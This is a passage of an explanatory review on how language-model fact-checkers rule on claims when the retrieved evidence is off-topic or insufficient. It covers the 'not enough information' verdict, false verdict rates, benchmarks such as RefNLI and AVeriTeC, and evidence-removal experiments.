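# How language-model checkers rule on claims when the retrieved source is off-topic

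## What should a checker say when its source does not bear on the claim?

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge claims against written evidence. The claim might come from a politician's speech, a lawyer's brief, a report on a piece of code or a chatbot's answer. The evidence is usually a handful of passages that a search has pulled from a source such as Wikipedia, case law, a contract or a database of software flaws. In many recent systems, a language model, which is a program trained on very large amounts of text, reads the claim alongside the evidence and returns a verdict. Researchers call this part of the system the verifier or the checker.

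Retrieved evidence often doesn't settle the claim. The source may be off-topic, meaning it is about a different person, case, product or event, or it may be about the right subject but not address the point at issue. In either case, the correct verdict is "not enough information" (NEI). A checker that answers "supported" or "refuted" anyway commits over-assertion. This is an error even if the answer happens to match the truth, because the person relying on it believes that a source supports the verdict when none does.

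### From claim to verdict

*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) describes a three-step framework from early research (identify the claim, retrieve evidence, generate a verdict) that still guides the field. In practice, checkers often add a fourth step to combine verdicts, because each retrieved passage can produce its own.

The system first extracts claims, splitting any sentence that contains several assertions. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), for instance, the language model breaks a complex claim into sub-claims and gathers evidence on them before it rules on the whole claim.

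A retriever scores passages by their similarity to the claim and returns the top few. Some retrievers count shared words and give rare words more weight. Others turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Neither method measures whether a passage settles the claim, and a retriever set to return ten passages will return ten even if all of them are poor matches. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each claim and remarked that most would not be about the entity or event in the claim.

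Checkers often receive poor evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested several retrievers on social-media posts about climate, with about 394,000 scientific abstracts to search. The best retriever's first five results contained under 12% of the abstracts that annotators had marked as supporting or refuting the posts. When the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with those the annotators had chosen, verdict accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points across their tests.

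Next the checker compares claim and passage. Most designs treat this as natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The passage plays the part of the first text and the claim the part of the second. (The people who label NLI data usually assume that both texts describe the same events, an assumption that a retrieved passage can easily break.) The three relations become three verdicts:

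- "Supported": the evidence establishes the claim.
- "Refuted": the evidence contradicts the claim.
- "Not enough information": the evidence does neither.

"Supported" and "refuted" are the decided verdicts. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, stress that "not enough information" (NEI) applies to a claim paired with evidence, never to a claim alone. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" and a paragraph about puffins form an NEI pair. The model may well have learned the right answer in training, but the paragraph doesn't contain it.

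Some systems have no separate verdict for insufficient evidence. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) prompts the model to label a claim "not_supported" when the evidence is mixed, insufficient or inconclusive. Anyone reading that label can't tell whether the evidence contradicts the claim or doesn't address it.

In the last step, aggregation, a simple rule lets any decided verdict outrank NEI, which is reasonable because one good passage among ten should be enough. But the rule also multiplies errors. If a checker wrongly rules on only 5% of the passages that settle nothing, and a claim comes back with ten of them, the chance of at least one unfounded verdict is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the errors are independent. Other systems put all the passages into one prompt and ask for a single verdict, and some, as Usmanova and colleagues note, let the checker request another search when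 its confidence is low. That last design depends heavily on the checker recognizing when its evidence is insufficient.

### Relevance, sufficiency and support

A checker's single verdict combines three judgements: whether the passage bears on the claim at all (relevance), whether the evidence as a whole is enough to decide the claim (sufficiency), and whether that evidence is for or against it (support).

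Lawyers have long distinguished relevance from sufficiency. The U.S. Code's *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence* (2011) counts evidence as relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and the fact matters to the case. The committee notes on the rule treat relevance as a relation between an item and the matter to be proved, so no document is relevant in itself. They defend this low standard with an old lawyers' saying, "A brick is not a wall". The commentary on the same rule in the Hawaii Revised Statutes adds that courts should test the wall only once all the bricks are in place.

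*Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to language models that search their own records of past conversations. In one example, a user asks how many days a camera accessory took to arrive. The search finds the order, dated February 5, and other notes about photography, but misses the record of the arrival on February 10. The order record is relevant, but without the arrival date the model can't work out that delivery took five days.

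Probability gives relevance an exact definition. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, take it from Bayesian epistemology, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities. Evidence E is irrelevant to a claim H exactly when

P(H | E) = P(H),

that is, when learning E leaves the probability of H where it was. Evidence that raises the probability confirms the claim, and evidence that lowers it disconfirms the claim. (Strictly, both sides also depend on background knowledge.) The same condition appears in Bayes' rule for odds:

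P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)].

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false, and irrelevant evidence has a ratio of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* gives a contrasting example in which type A blood is found at a crime scene. The accused has type A, as does half of the suspect population. The blood is certain to match if he is guilty and has a 50% chance of matching if he is innocent, so the ratio is 2 to 1. The match is therefore relevant, but with ten equally likely suspects it only raises the probability of his guilt from 10% to about 18%, which is far from sufficient to establish it.

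A checker's verdict has to depend on what the evidence contributes. A threshold on P(H | E), the probability of the claim given the evidence, cannot show this. Suppose a checker returns "supported" whenever P(H | E) is above 0.95. If the model learned in training that a claim is almost certainly true, P(H | E) stays near 1 even when the source is an irrelevant paragraph about puffins, and the checker still returns "supported".

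*Sufficient Context* (2024) avoids this problem by defining a passage as sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. Entailment tests a particular answer, whereas this definition requires only that an answer exist. The same test works for a claim once someone rewrites it as a yes-or-no question. If the passage yields neither a yes nor a no, the verdict is NEI, and the checker doesn't have to decide whether the passage supports or refutes the claim. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) similarly separates the two decisions in a fact-checking agent, with one guidance file on whether the evidence is sufficient and another on whether it supports or refutes the claim.

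The probabilistic definition has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an accused man who drove to a certain town, to commit a murder according to the prosecution and to visit his mother according to the defence. The drive fits both stories equally well, so its likelihood ratio is 1, yet courts admit evidence of it. This dispute matters little for a checker, because the drive alone doesn't settle the claim under either view. A looser definition of relevance causes more trouble. The annotation guide in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) has annotators mark a passage as relevant if it concerns the same people, places or subject, even when it cannot settle the claim. A filter based on this definition would remove the passage about puffins but keep every on-topic passage that does not bear on the claim.

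### One claim, five pieces of evidence

Take an invented claim: "In *Orrin v. Tellway* (2016), at page 412, the appeal court held that a warehouse owner must pay for customers' goods that a flood destroys." A retriever might return any of the five results below, and the correct verdict for each is "not enough information".

When the search fails, the evidence field is empty or holds a stock phrase such as "no evidence found". A checker can detect this from the format, without reading the claim.

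**A random passage.** The field holds the paragraph about puffins. Logically nothing has changed, since irrelevant evidence, as Jeremy Bentham wrote, "proves nothing: as well might one say, no evidence" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Legal Concept of Evidence*). But the field now contains prose, so the checker has to compare it with the claim to notice the mismatch, though counting shared words would be enough.

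Suppose the retrieved passage is about a different case from the one in the claim. It comes from *Dunmore v. Castle Storage*, where the court held that a warehouse owner need *not* pay for goods that a flood destroys. The passage doesn't refute the claim, even though it has nearly the same wording and the opposite outcome, because two courts can rule differently. The checker must notice that the case names differ and give that more weight than the matching words. Judges follow one another, so *Dunmore* might make the claimed holding a little less likely, but not nearly enough to decide the matter. A passage with no case name, only "the court held that the owner must pay", is harder to handle. Chen and colleagues label such pairs "ambiguous" and hold that a checker should not guess which case the words describe.

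A retrieved passage can come from the right case but the wrong page. For example, page 398 of *Orrin v. Tellway* discusses whether Orrin filed his appeal in time, but the sentence that decides the claim may be fourteen pages later. The parties, court and year are all correct, so comparing names won't reveal the problem. To rule "not enough information" (NEI), the checker has to compare the issue in the passage with the issue in the claim.

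**The passage is from the right case but doesn't contain the ruling.** It describes the flood. Tellway had two warnings that week, moved its own stock upstairs and left Orrin's crates on the ground floor. The names and subject match, and these facts make the claimed holding *more* probable, so the passage is relevant even in the strict sense. But a reader who finds Tellway's conduct shabby will assume the claimed ruling without noticing that it is missing, and a model that has read thousands of judgments can do the same.

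This last verdict is correct only for an excerpt. If the checker had the complete judgment and it contained no such holding, the checker could properly answer "refuted", since the claim is about what the court held. Whether an omission counts against a claim depends on whether the document is complete and would have included the point if the claim were true.

This order of difficulty is inferred from how many clues remain, and the evidence for it is partial. Kim and colleagues gave two OpenAI models from 2024 science questions together with passages that belonged to other questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 67% with no passage to 53%, and GPT-4o's from 73% to 70%. Passages from a completely different field lowered accuracy less than passages from the same field. That fits the step from puffins to *Dunmore*, though the models were answering questions rather than returning verdicts, and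 both are now old. Even people have trouble telling the finer steps apart. Two annotators working for Qiu and colleagues agreed 94.8% of the time on whether a claim and a closely related passage were an NEI pair, but only 54.9% of the time on the kind of insufficiency.

### The false verdict rate

The key measure is the false verdict rate, the share of claim-evidence pairs correctly labeled NEI that receive a decided verdict from the checker. It is the sum of false support, the share of those pairs marked "supported", and false refutation, the share marked "refuted". False support gives a claim a source it doesn't have, while false refutation can lead to the removal of a true sentence because of a passage about something else. Qiu and colleagues recommend reporting the two separately and regard confident acceptance on insufficient evidence as the central risk in use.

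Overall accuracy can hide all of this. Here are invented results for a checker on 1,000 pairs:

| Correct label | Checker: "supported" | Checker: "refuted" | Checker: NEI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 570 | 15 | 15 | 600 |
| Refuted | 15 | 276 | 9 | 300 |
| NEI | 45 | 25 | 30 | 100 |

The checker is right on 876 pairs, an accuracy of 87.6%. Its false verdict rate is 70%, made up of 45% false support and 25% false refutation. Accuracy is still high because only a tenth of the test pairs are NEI. If the same checker were used with a retriever that usually returns off-topic sources, so that 800 of 1,000 pairs were NEI and the other two labels had 100 each, its accuracy would drop to about 43%.

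Macro-F1, which weights every label equally, however rare, comes to about 74% on the invented table, which would raise some suspicion. Usmanova and colleagues warn that accuracy and macro-F1 can differ by up to 20 points for the same model when some labels are much more common than others. But a low macro-F1 doesn't show which label is failing, or in which direction.

Even the false verdict rate can make a checker look better than it is. Suppose that 30 of the 100 NEI pairs in the table had empty evidence fields, and that the checker got only those right. Its false verdict rate would be 70% overall but 100% on real passages, because it never recognised one as uninformative. The rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the evidence the checker was given.

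A checker can also achieve a false verdict rate of zero by always answering "not enough information" (NEI). Qiu and colleagues saw a milder form of this in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024 that they prompted without further training. It correctly returned NEI on 96.3% of 54 difficult pairs, a false verdict rate under 4%. But on the wider test it returned NEI for 45.3% of pairs when 34.5% deserved it, and "refuted" for only 9.3% when the true share was 22.6%.

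## How often do checkers rule on passages about something else?

The most direct measurement comes from RefNLI, a test set built by Chen and colleagues. They took claims from FEVER and VitaminC, two public collections of claims for checking against Wikipedia, and searched Wikipedia by keyword for each claim. RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model trained here for NLI, then compared the claim with every sentence in the top ten passages. The researchers kept the pairs where RoBERTa had returned a decided verdict on a sentence from the wrong Wikipedia page, drew a random sample, and labeled 1,143 pairs by hand.

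In 905 of those pairs, the sentence could neither support nor contradict the claim on any reading. Another 135 were ambiguous, 66 were real contradictions and 37 were real entailments. Three of the researchers labeled 102 claims separately and agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

RoBERTa returned "contradiction" for one of the neutral pairs, which combines the claim that Wales has a large region rich in coal with a sentence about newly found deposits of rare-earth elements. The sentence doesn't say where the deposits are, but even a find in Wales would have no bearing on the claim, because coal isn't a rare-earth element.

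### Why so many of the errors are contradictions

Chen and colleagues trace this kind of error to what they call reference determinacy, the labelers' assumption that both texts describe the same events. In their example from SNLI, a large NLI dataset, one text reads "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people", and the other reads "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five annotators labeled the pair a contradiction. That is reasonable if both sentences describe the same road at the same moment, since a road with a crowd on it isn't lonely. Without that assumption, the scenes are unrelated and the label should be neutral.

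Assuming that the two texts share a context is practical for dataset builders. Annotators usually get one text and write the other to go with it, so the assumption holds for most pairs. Without it, almost no statements except general facts could contradict each other. But such pairs give a model little training in detecting when two texts are about different things.

A plausible reason that checkers return false contradictions more often than false entailments is that an unrelated sentence has to resemble the claim to pass as support, whereas it only has to say something different about what the model treats as the same subject to pass as a contradiction. Most sentences about other subjects do. RoBERTa's verdicts on FEVER fit this explanation. On sentences from the wrong pages, it returned "contradiction" much more often than "entailment", even when the claim was true.

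Contradictions may also be harder to learn. Models trained and tested on MNLI, another dataset that makes the assumption, score lowest on contradictions. The largest model tested had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 88 on contradictions, 92 on neutral pairs and 94 on entailments. That gap is much smaller than the one on RefNLI, so difficulty alone is unlikely to fully explain the RefNLI results.

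The training data clearly matter. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, an older Google language model, on different mixtures of five NLI datasets. Trained on SNLI alone, it labeled only 22% of RefNLI's neutral pairs correctly. Trained on ANLI alone, it reached 67%, and ANLI is arguably the dataset whose annotators were least bound by the assumption. The datasets differ in many other ways too, as the researchers point out. (Filtering suspect pairs out of the training data helps somewhat, which a later section takes up.)

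People also have trouble separating "contradiction" from "neutral". In a dataset where 100 people labeled each pair without being told to assume a shared context, votes for the two labels on SNLI pairs had a correlation of only −0.08, where −1 would mean that people separated them cleanly. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to ambiguous references. This explanation is less well supported, because the correlations they report for ambiguous and unambiguous pairs show the opposite of the pattern they describe.

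### What "over 80%" measures

The abstract reports that both fine-tuned models and prompted language models fail to recognize mismatched contexts, "leading to > 80% false contradiction" predictions. This figure describes precision, meaning that over 80% of the models' "contradiction" answers were wrong. The false verdict rate, which is the share of irrelevant sentences that models call contradictions, is usually much lower.

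| Model | Neutral pairs given a decided verdict | "Contradiction" verdicts that were wrong | "Entailment" verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on SNLI only | 78% | 92% | 49% |
| T5, trained on MNLI only | 58% | 89% | 37% |
| T5, trained on all five datasets | 46% | 84% | 74% |
| T5, trained on ANLI only | 33% | 81% | 61% |
| T5, trained on all but MNLI | 28% | 78% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, prompted with eight examples | 9.5% | 63% | 43% |

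Ten of the eleven T5 models pass the 80% mark. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the only prompted language model in the study, does not.

Gemini's precision and recall imply the underlying counts. It labeled 819 of the 905 neutral pairs correctly, or 90.5%. It answered "contradiction" 106 times and was right 39 times, or 37%. These two results look hard to reconcile until one remembers how rare true contradictions are in the set. If C is the number of true contradictions, N the number of neutral pairs, r the share of true contradictions that the model finds and f the share of neutral pairs that it wrongly calls contradictions, then

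precision = rC / (rC + fN).

For Gemini, r is 0.59 and C is 66, so rC is 39. The false refutation rate f is only about 0.074, but N is 905, so fN is about 67. (This assumes every wrong "contradiction" was a neutral pair, which is off by at most four.) Precision is therefore 39 / 106, or 37%. With 905 true contradictions and 905 neutral pairs, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 89%.

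Precision matters to an editor who sees only the claims that a checker has marked "refuted". On this mix of evidence, nearly two in three of those verdicts would be wrong. The false verdict rate is more useful for choosing between checkers, because it doesn't depend on how many true contradictions are in the test.

Neither number measures how common the error is in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only pairs that RoBERTa had already ruled on. At least 1,040 of its 1,143 verdicts (the neutral and ambiguous pairs, 91%) were unfounded, but RoBERTa's usual error rate can't be calculated from this, since the sentences it correctly called neutral were left out. Gemini's 9.5% is also an error rate on sentences that another model had already got wrong. As an invented example, suppose RoBERTa rules on one off-topic sentence in five, and Gemini errs on 9.5% of those and 1% of the rest. Gemini's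 overall error rate would then be 2.7%. It could be higher if Gemini makes more errors on the sentences that were left out.

The scores leave out the 135 ambiguous pairs, such as a claim that Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001 next to a sentence saying that "he" made his in 2009. A decided verdict on such a pair is unfounded too, so the published rates omit any errors of this kind. RefNLI also doesn't separate off-topic sentences from on-topic ones that neither support nor contradict the claim. Most of its neutral sentences are probably off-topic, since they come from the wrong page, but a "wrong" page can still contain relevant sentences. The 103 real entailments and contradictions came from such pages too, including a sentence that supports the claim that "Same Old Love" is a work of music by listing the television shows where someone performed it.

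RefNLI shows that checkers do rule on passages about something else, that these errors tend to be false refutations, and that the older fine-tuned checkers were far worse than a large prompted model. It is a good stress test but a poor measure of how often the error occurs in practice.

### An unrelated sentence in mathematics

*Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more reassuring result. The team took 31 sentences from abstracts in category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. For each sentence, three team members each wrote one statement that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither, which made 279 pairs. As a sanity check, they then replaced the first sentence in every pair with "Right adjoints preserve limits", which is true but unrelated, so the correct label for all 279 pairs became neutral.

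Four models from 2024 almost always answered "neutral". Llama 3.1 70B did worst, answering "neutral" on 96.1% of pairs and wrongly marking the rest (about 11) as supported. Qwen2 72B and Gemma 2 27B were both above 99%, and Mixtral 8x22B made no errors.

The same four models did far worse on the 93 original neutral pairs, where the first text was on the right subject but didn't settle the statement. They gave false verdicts on between 28% and 43% of these pairs. In one pair, the source sentence says that magnetic monopoles form an abelian group, and the statement drops the word "magnetic". None of the first five models tested labeled this pair neutral.

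The test was easy in several ways. De Paiva and colleagues used only one replacement sentence, and they had written the statements to depend as little as possible on outside facts, so the models had few remembered answers to use. Their script also counted unclassifiable answers as neutral, which makes the models look better here. This effect is probably small, because the same script recorded many verdicts other than neutral on the original pairs.

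The two studies are compatible because they chose their sentences differently. The mathematicians picked their replacement sentence without regard to the statements, whereas RefNLI's sentences were retrieved by a search engine for their resemblance to the claims, then narrowed to the most confusing ones using RoBERTa's mistakes. The models also differ in age, so we can't tell from these two results how much of the improvement comes from newer models and how much from an easier test. In practice, a checker's sources fall between these two cases. They come from a search engine, so they resemble the claim more than "Right adjoints preserve limits" does, but nobody has selected them for having caused an error.

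### More recent models

The evidence is less direct for newer models. The closest experiment is in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak of the company Hosho. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, to list the errors in answers that other systems had written from retrieved passages. On error-free answers, the model made 7.5 false accusations per answer when given the true source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with another item's source of the same task and length.

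The checker therefore did worse with the wrong source than with none. If it had first tested relevance, it should have set the source aside and done about as well as with an empty field. The complaint rate is not a false verdict rate, though, because the model could only list defects or not, with no option to answer "not enough information". A complaint that a sentence lacks support in the wrong source is also, in a sense, correct. The test had only 50 error-free answers, and the results pool complaints from three runs, which raises every count.

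Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, 63 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of claims that professional fact-checkers had already ruled on. The model matched the fact-checkers' verdicts 81.0% of the time with no evidence, 87.3% with the right evidence, and only 38.1% with passages from a simple word-matching search. Some of this large drop may reflect appropriate caution rather than over-assertion. The benchmark scores a verdict against the truth of the claim, so a model that sees ten useless passages and correctly answers "not enough information" is marked wrong, just as it would be for a false "refuted". On 55 climate claims the drop was much smaller, from 69.1% with no evidence to 60.0%.

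*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) has the same problem. Shah damaged the evidence for 190 claims in each of four languages, using four kinds of damage. The least harmful kind replaced 40% or 70% of the sentences with random ones in the same language. At the 40% level, Llama 3.1 8B's score on German claims fell only from 70.5% to 66.8%. But much of the original article remained, so no pair was fully off-topic. Shah also scored only claims whose correct label was "refuted", so a model that kept answering "refuted" after the deciding sentences were gone would have looked robust.

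A cruder experiment suggests the opposite of what the mathematical test did. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) attached citations to false claims and found that randomly chosen citations raised hallucination rates in three small models. In two of them, random citations raised the rate more than citations that matched the claim's subject did. The experiment counted hallucinated responses rather than verdicts, so it is only loosely relevant to checkers.

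Newer models may not always compare the subjects of two texts before they label them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from NLI pairs, which removes most of the information about who or what each text describes. The models that answered without reasoning first kept between 36% and 72% of their advantage over guessing on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, which was designed to be free of giveaway wording. The researchers conclude that the models pick up cues such as negation in the second text. None of the pairs had an off-topic source, but a model that can label a pair without its nouns can also label one whose nouns don't match.

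Some designers now write a rule for off-topic passages into the prompt. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs its checker that a passage about a different thing with the same name, such as a planet instead of a chemical element, can neither support nor refute the claim.

### How the error grows with the number of passages

The 40% chance of an unfounded verdict in ten passages, at an error rate of 5%, is one case of a general formula. If p is the false verdict rate per passage and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one unfounded verdict in k uninformative passages is

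1 − (1 − p)^k.

When p is small this is roughly k times p, and it flattens out as it approaches 1.

| Rate per passage (p) | 5 passages | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 9.5% (Gemini 1.0 Ultra on RefNLI) | 39% | 63% | 99% |

The last column is plausible because a checker that works sentence by sentence, as RoBERTa did for RefNLI, makes fifty comparisons if ten passages have five sentences each. The bottom row is too pessimistic for ordinary retrieval if most off-topic sentences are easier than RefNLI's.

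Even if one of the ten passages is relevant, the other nine, at 5% each, still have a 37% chance of producing at least one unfounded verdict. If that verdict is "refuted" and the claim is true, the system has to choose between a correct verdict and a false one.

By the same formula, p must be about 0.5% or less to keep the chance of an unfounded verdict under 5% with ten uninformative passages. Small tests can't confirm a rate that low. Mixtral's perfect score on 279 pairs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1% at the 95% confidence level, which would produce an unfounded verdict about 10% of the time over ten passages.

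The independence assumption is false in most real systems, since the same model judges the same claim every time. Some claims tend to get a verdict whatever the source, perhaps because the model has memorized the answer or because the wording contains a cue. Suppose that half of all claims never cause an error and the other half cause one on 10% of passages. The average p is still 5%, but the chance of at least one unfounded verdict in ten passages is about 33%, not 40%. If instead 5% of claims cause an error on every passage and the rest never do, the chance is only 5%. In general, if claims differ in their error rates and the errors are otherwise independent, using the average rate in the formula overstates the chance of at least one error. Near-duplicate passages have a similar effect, because ten copies of a paragraph are closer to one opportunity for error than to ten.

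Clustered errors affect fewer claims but are harder to catch. A system could report a verdict only when at least two passages produce decided verdicts. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 5%, this rule cuts the chance of an unfounded verdict in ten passages from 40% to about 9%. In the extreme clustered case, where all ten passages produce unfounded verdicts together, the rule doesn't reduce the chance of error, and the user sees ten sources that appear to agree.

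The formula doesn't apply to a checker that reads all its passages in a single prompt. Kumar and colleagues tested something close to this by placing the true source among two, five or ten irrelevant documents. The share of real errors that Gemini 2.5 Flash found then fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the source altogether caused a much larger drop, so irrelevant text seems to do much less damage when the right passage is also present.

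## What happens when the deciding evidence is removed?

Running the same claim twice, once with the evidence that settles it and once without, helps show why a checker reached its verdict, which a verdict on a bad source can't show by itself. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, by Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, does this with 300 claims from AVeriTeC. The correct label is "supported" for 105 claims, "refuted" for 105, NEI for 45 and "conflicting evidence" for 45.

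Each claim had two packets, each usually containing eight passages. The full packet held the question-and-answer notes that AVeriTeC's annotators wrote about the claim, topped up with notes on other claims. The stripped packet held only notes on other claims. The researchers picked the notes on other claims for their word overlap with the claim, so they look like evidence and often concern a related topic. Nothing in a packet showed which claim a note belonged to. The researchers prompted the model to use only the packet, not to fill gaps from memory, and to answer NEI if evidence was missing.

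Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model with about 9 billion parameters, still returned a decided verdict on 43 of the 300 stripped packets (14%). The 27-billion-parameter version did so on 21 (7%). These percentages may slightly overstate the rate of false verdicts, because a note written for one claim can happen to bear on another.

The full packets allow a rough comparison with sources on the right subject. Even the annotators' own notes don't contain enough to decide the 45 NEI claims. The 9B judge failed to answer NEI on 12 of them (27%) and the 27B judge on 7 (16%), about twice their rates on the stripped packets. The sample is small and a few of those failures may be malformed replies, but the mathematics test by de Paiva and colleagues is consistent with this result.

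### What a larger model and extra roles changed

The 27B judge looks safer, but it also decided fewer claims when the evidence was there, 146 on full packets against the 9B judge's 203. It was right on 156 claims and the 9B judge on 186, a difference of −10.0 points (95% interval −15.3 to −4.7). One claim named two men whom a court had jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The packet described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The 9B judge accepted the packet as support, as the annotators had, while the 27B judge answered NEI.

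A short calculation shows how much of the difference is general reluctance. With the evidence present, the 9B judge decided 203 claims and left 97 undecided. Without it, the split was 43 to 257. The odds of a decided verdict therefore fell by a factor of 12.5. For the 27B judge, which went from 146 against 154 to 21 against 279, the factor is 12.6. By this measure the two models were equally good at noticing that the evidence had gone, and the larger one simply decided less often. (Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompt on the 9B model and ran every model in compressed form with reasoning switched off, so this may not hold for large models in general.)

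The team also tested a procedure with several roles, called a Tribunal. Two models propose quotations for or against the claim, and code checks that each quotation appears in the packet. An auditor model then reads the quotations but is not told what they are meant to prove. If the auditor's reading matches the proposer's and the finding passes further rules, code issues a verdict; otherwise, the Tribunal abstains.

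| Checker | Right, full packet | Decided, full packet | Decided, stripped packet | Of those, matching the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 186 | 203 | 43 | 27 (63%) |
| 27B judge | 156 | 146 | 21 | 17 (81%) |
| Tribunal, all 9B | 164 | 166 | 38 | 28 (74%) |
| Tribunal, 9B with 27B auditor | 153 | 149 | 25 | 19 (76%) |

On stripped packets, the all-9B Tribunal decided 1.7 points fewer claims than the 9B judge (−5.7 to +2.0), so the extra roles made no clear difference. Using the 27B model as the auditor lowered the rate by 6.0 points (−9.3 to −2.7), but the 27B judge alone decided even less often, with a fraction of the compute. The Tribunals also did poorly when measured by odds, since removing the deciding evidence lowered their odds of deciding by factors of only 8.5 and 10.9.

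A Tribunal can go wrong even when every quotation is genuine, as it did on the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals". The stripped packet for this claim included a note, from an unrelated news story, that a statement came from "A prank website called React 365". Both proposers offered this as a refutation, the 9B auditor agreed, and the code returned "refuted". The quotation shared only the number 365 with the claim, and the 27B auditor rejected it. Neither single judge ruled on that packet.

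On full packets, running the 9B judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict added 3.3 points (+0.3 to +6.7). Replacing the judge's verdict with the Tribunal's whenever the Tribunal reached one added 3.0 points (0.0 to +6.0). Using an auditor from a different model family, Gemma, changed the 27B Tribunal's score by +2.7 points (−1.3 to +6.7), which is compatible with no effect. With the evidence stripped, however, replacing the judge's verdicts made results worse, because the Tribunal ruled on 15 claims that the 9B judge had correctly left undecided. Because this second stage can only add decided verdicts, it is a poor safeguard against unfounded ones.

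### Where did the correct answers come from?

When the deciding evidence was removed from the packets, between 63% and 81% of the checkers' verdicts still matched the correct label, which is surprisingly high. A correct verdict might have come from the model's training data, from the notes left in the packet, or from luck.

Luck is the easiest explanation to test. Of the 300 claims in the sample, 105 are supported and 105 are refuted, so a verdict of either kind on a randomly chosen claim would match 35% of the time. At that rate, the 9B judge would match on about 15 of its 43 verdicts, and the 27B judge on about 7 of its 21. They actually matched on 27 and 17. Gaps this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries. If the judges had somehow ruled only on supported or refuted claims and then guessed which was which, half their verdicts would match. The 27B judge's result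 would still be very unlikely (about 0.4%), but the 9B judge's would not be especially surprising (about 6%).

Choosing between memory and leftover notes is harder. Most of the decided verdicts repeated what the same checker had said with the full packet (33 of 43 for the 9B judge), but both explanations predict that. Pavlíček and colleagues take the high match rate as a sign that the notes often did bear on the claim. That doesn't follow, since a model that remembers the answer can also go looking for a quotation to fit it. A few more runs would settle the matter:

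| Check | Expected if memory is the cause | Expected if leftover notes are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Give the checker an empty packet | Most verdicts return | Verdicts become NEI |
| Choose the other claims' notes at random | Most verdicts remain | Most verdicts disappear |
| Use claims about events after the model's training | Match falls to the chance rate | Match stays high |
| Have people read the packets behind decided verdicts | They find nothing decisive | They find the answer |

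The easiest check is to give the model an empty evidence packet. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* includes such a run because its benchmark claims may have been in the models' training data. This check isn't decisive alone, since a model may abstain only because the evidence field is empty. Filling the field with random notes avoids that problem.

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested a different model, Qwen3-14B, on AVeriTeC. They gave it 2,554 true or false claims without evidence and told it to answer from its own knowledge. It was right on 71.0%, barely above the 67.9% it would have scored by always answering "false". When they replaced names, places and dates with placeholders, accuracy fell only to 67.8%. The model therefore seems to remember almost nothing about these claims.

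The totals are misleading, though. With the names hidden, the model recognised 13% of the true claims, down from 42%, and 94% of the false claims, up from 85%. These changes nearly cancelled in the totals because most of the claims are false. On a set with equal numbers of true and false claims, the rates with the names visible would give an accuracy of 63%. Memory of this strength could account for the 9B judge's match rate, but this doesn't prove that it did.

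Hiding names also makes a claim harder to judge, so Lu and Setiawan repeated the test on GPT-2-XL, an old model whose training text predates 97.5% of the claims. With names hidden, its recognition of true claims rose from 39% to 69%. This is a weak control, because GPT-2-XL did worse than if it had always given the same answer, and it shifted towards "true" whatever the claim was about. Comparing the shifts on true and false claims is more convincing. Hiding names cut Qwen's probability of "true" by 28 points on true claims and 9 on false ones, whereas GPT-2-XL's shifted about equally on both. Some of Qwen's gap may arise because it already called most false claims false, which left less room for its probability of "true" to fall.

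### Removing the sentences a checker cites

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested a case closer to an on-topic source that lacks the deciding evidence than to an off-topic source. They gave a checker a claim and a document, deleted the sentences it cited for its verdict, and asked again, repeating this four times. The correct label for every claim was "supported" or "refuted". A checker that depends on its evidence should switch to "not enough information" (NEI) once that evidence is gone.

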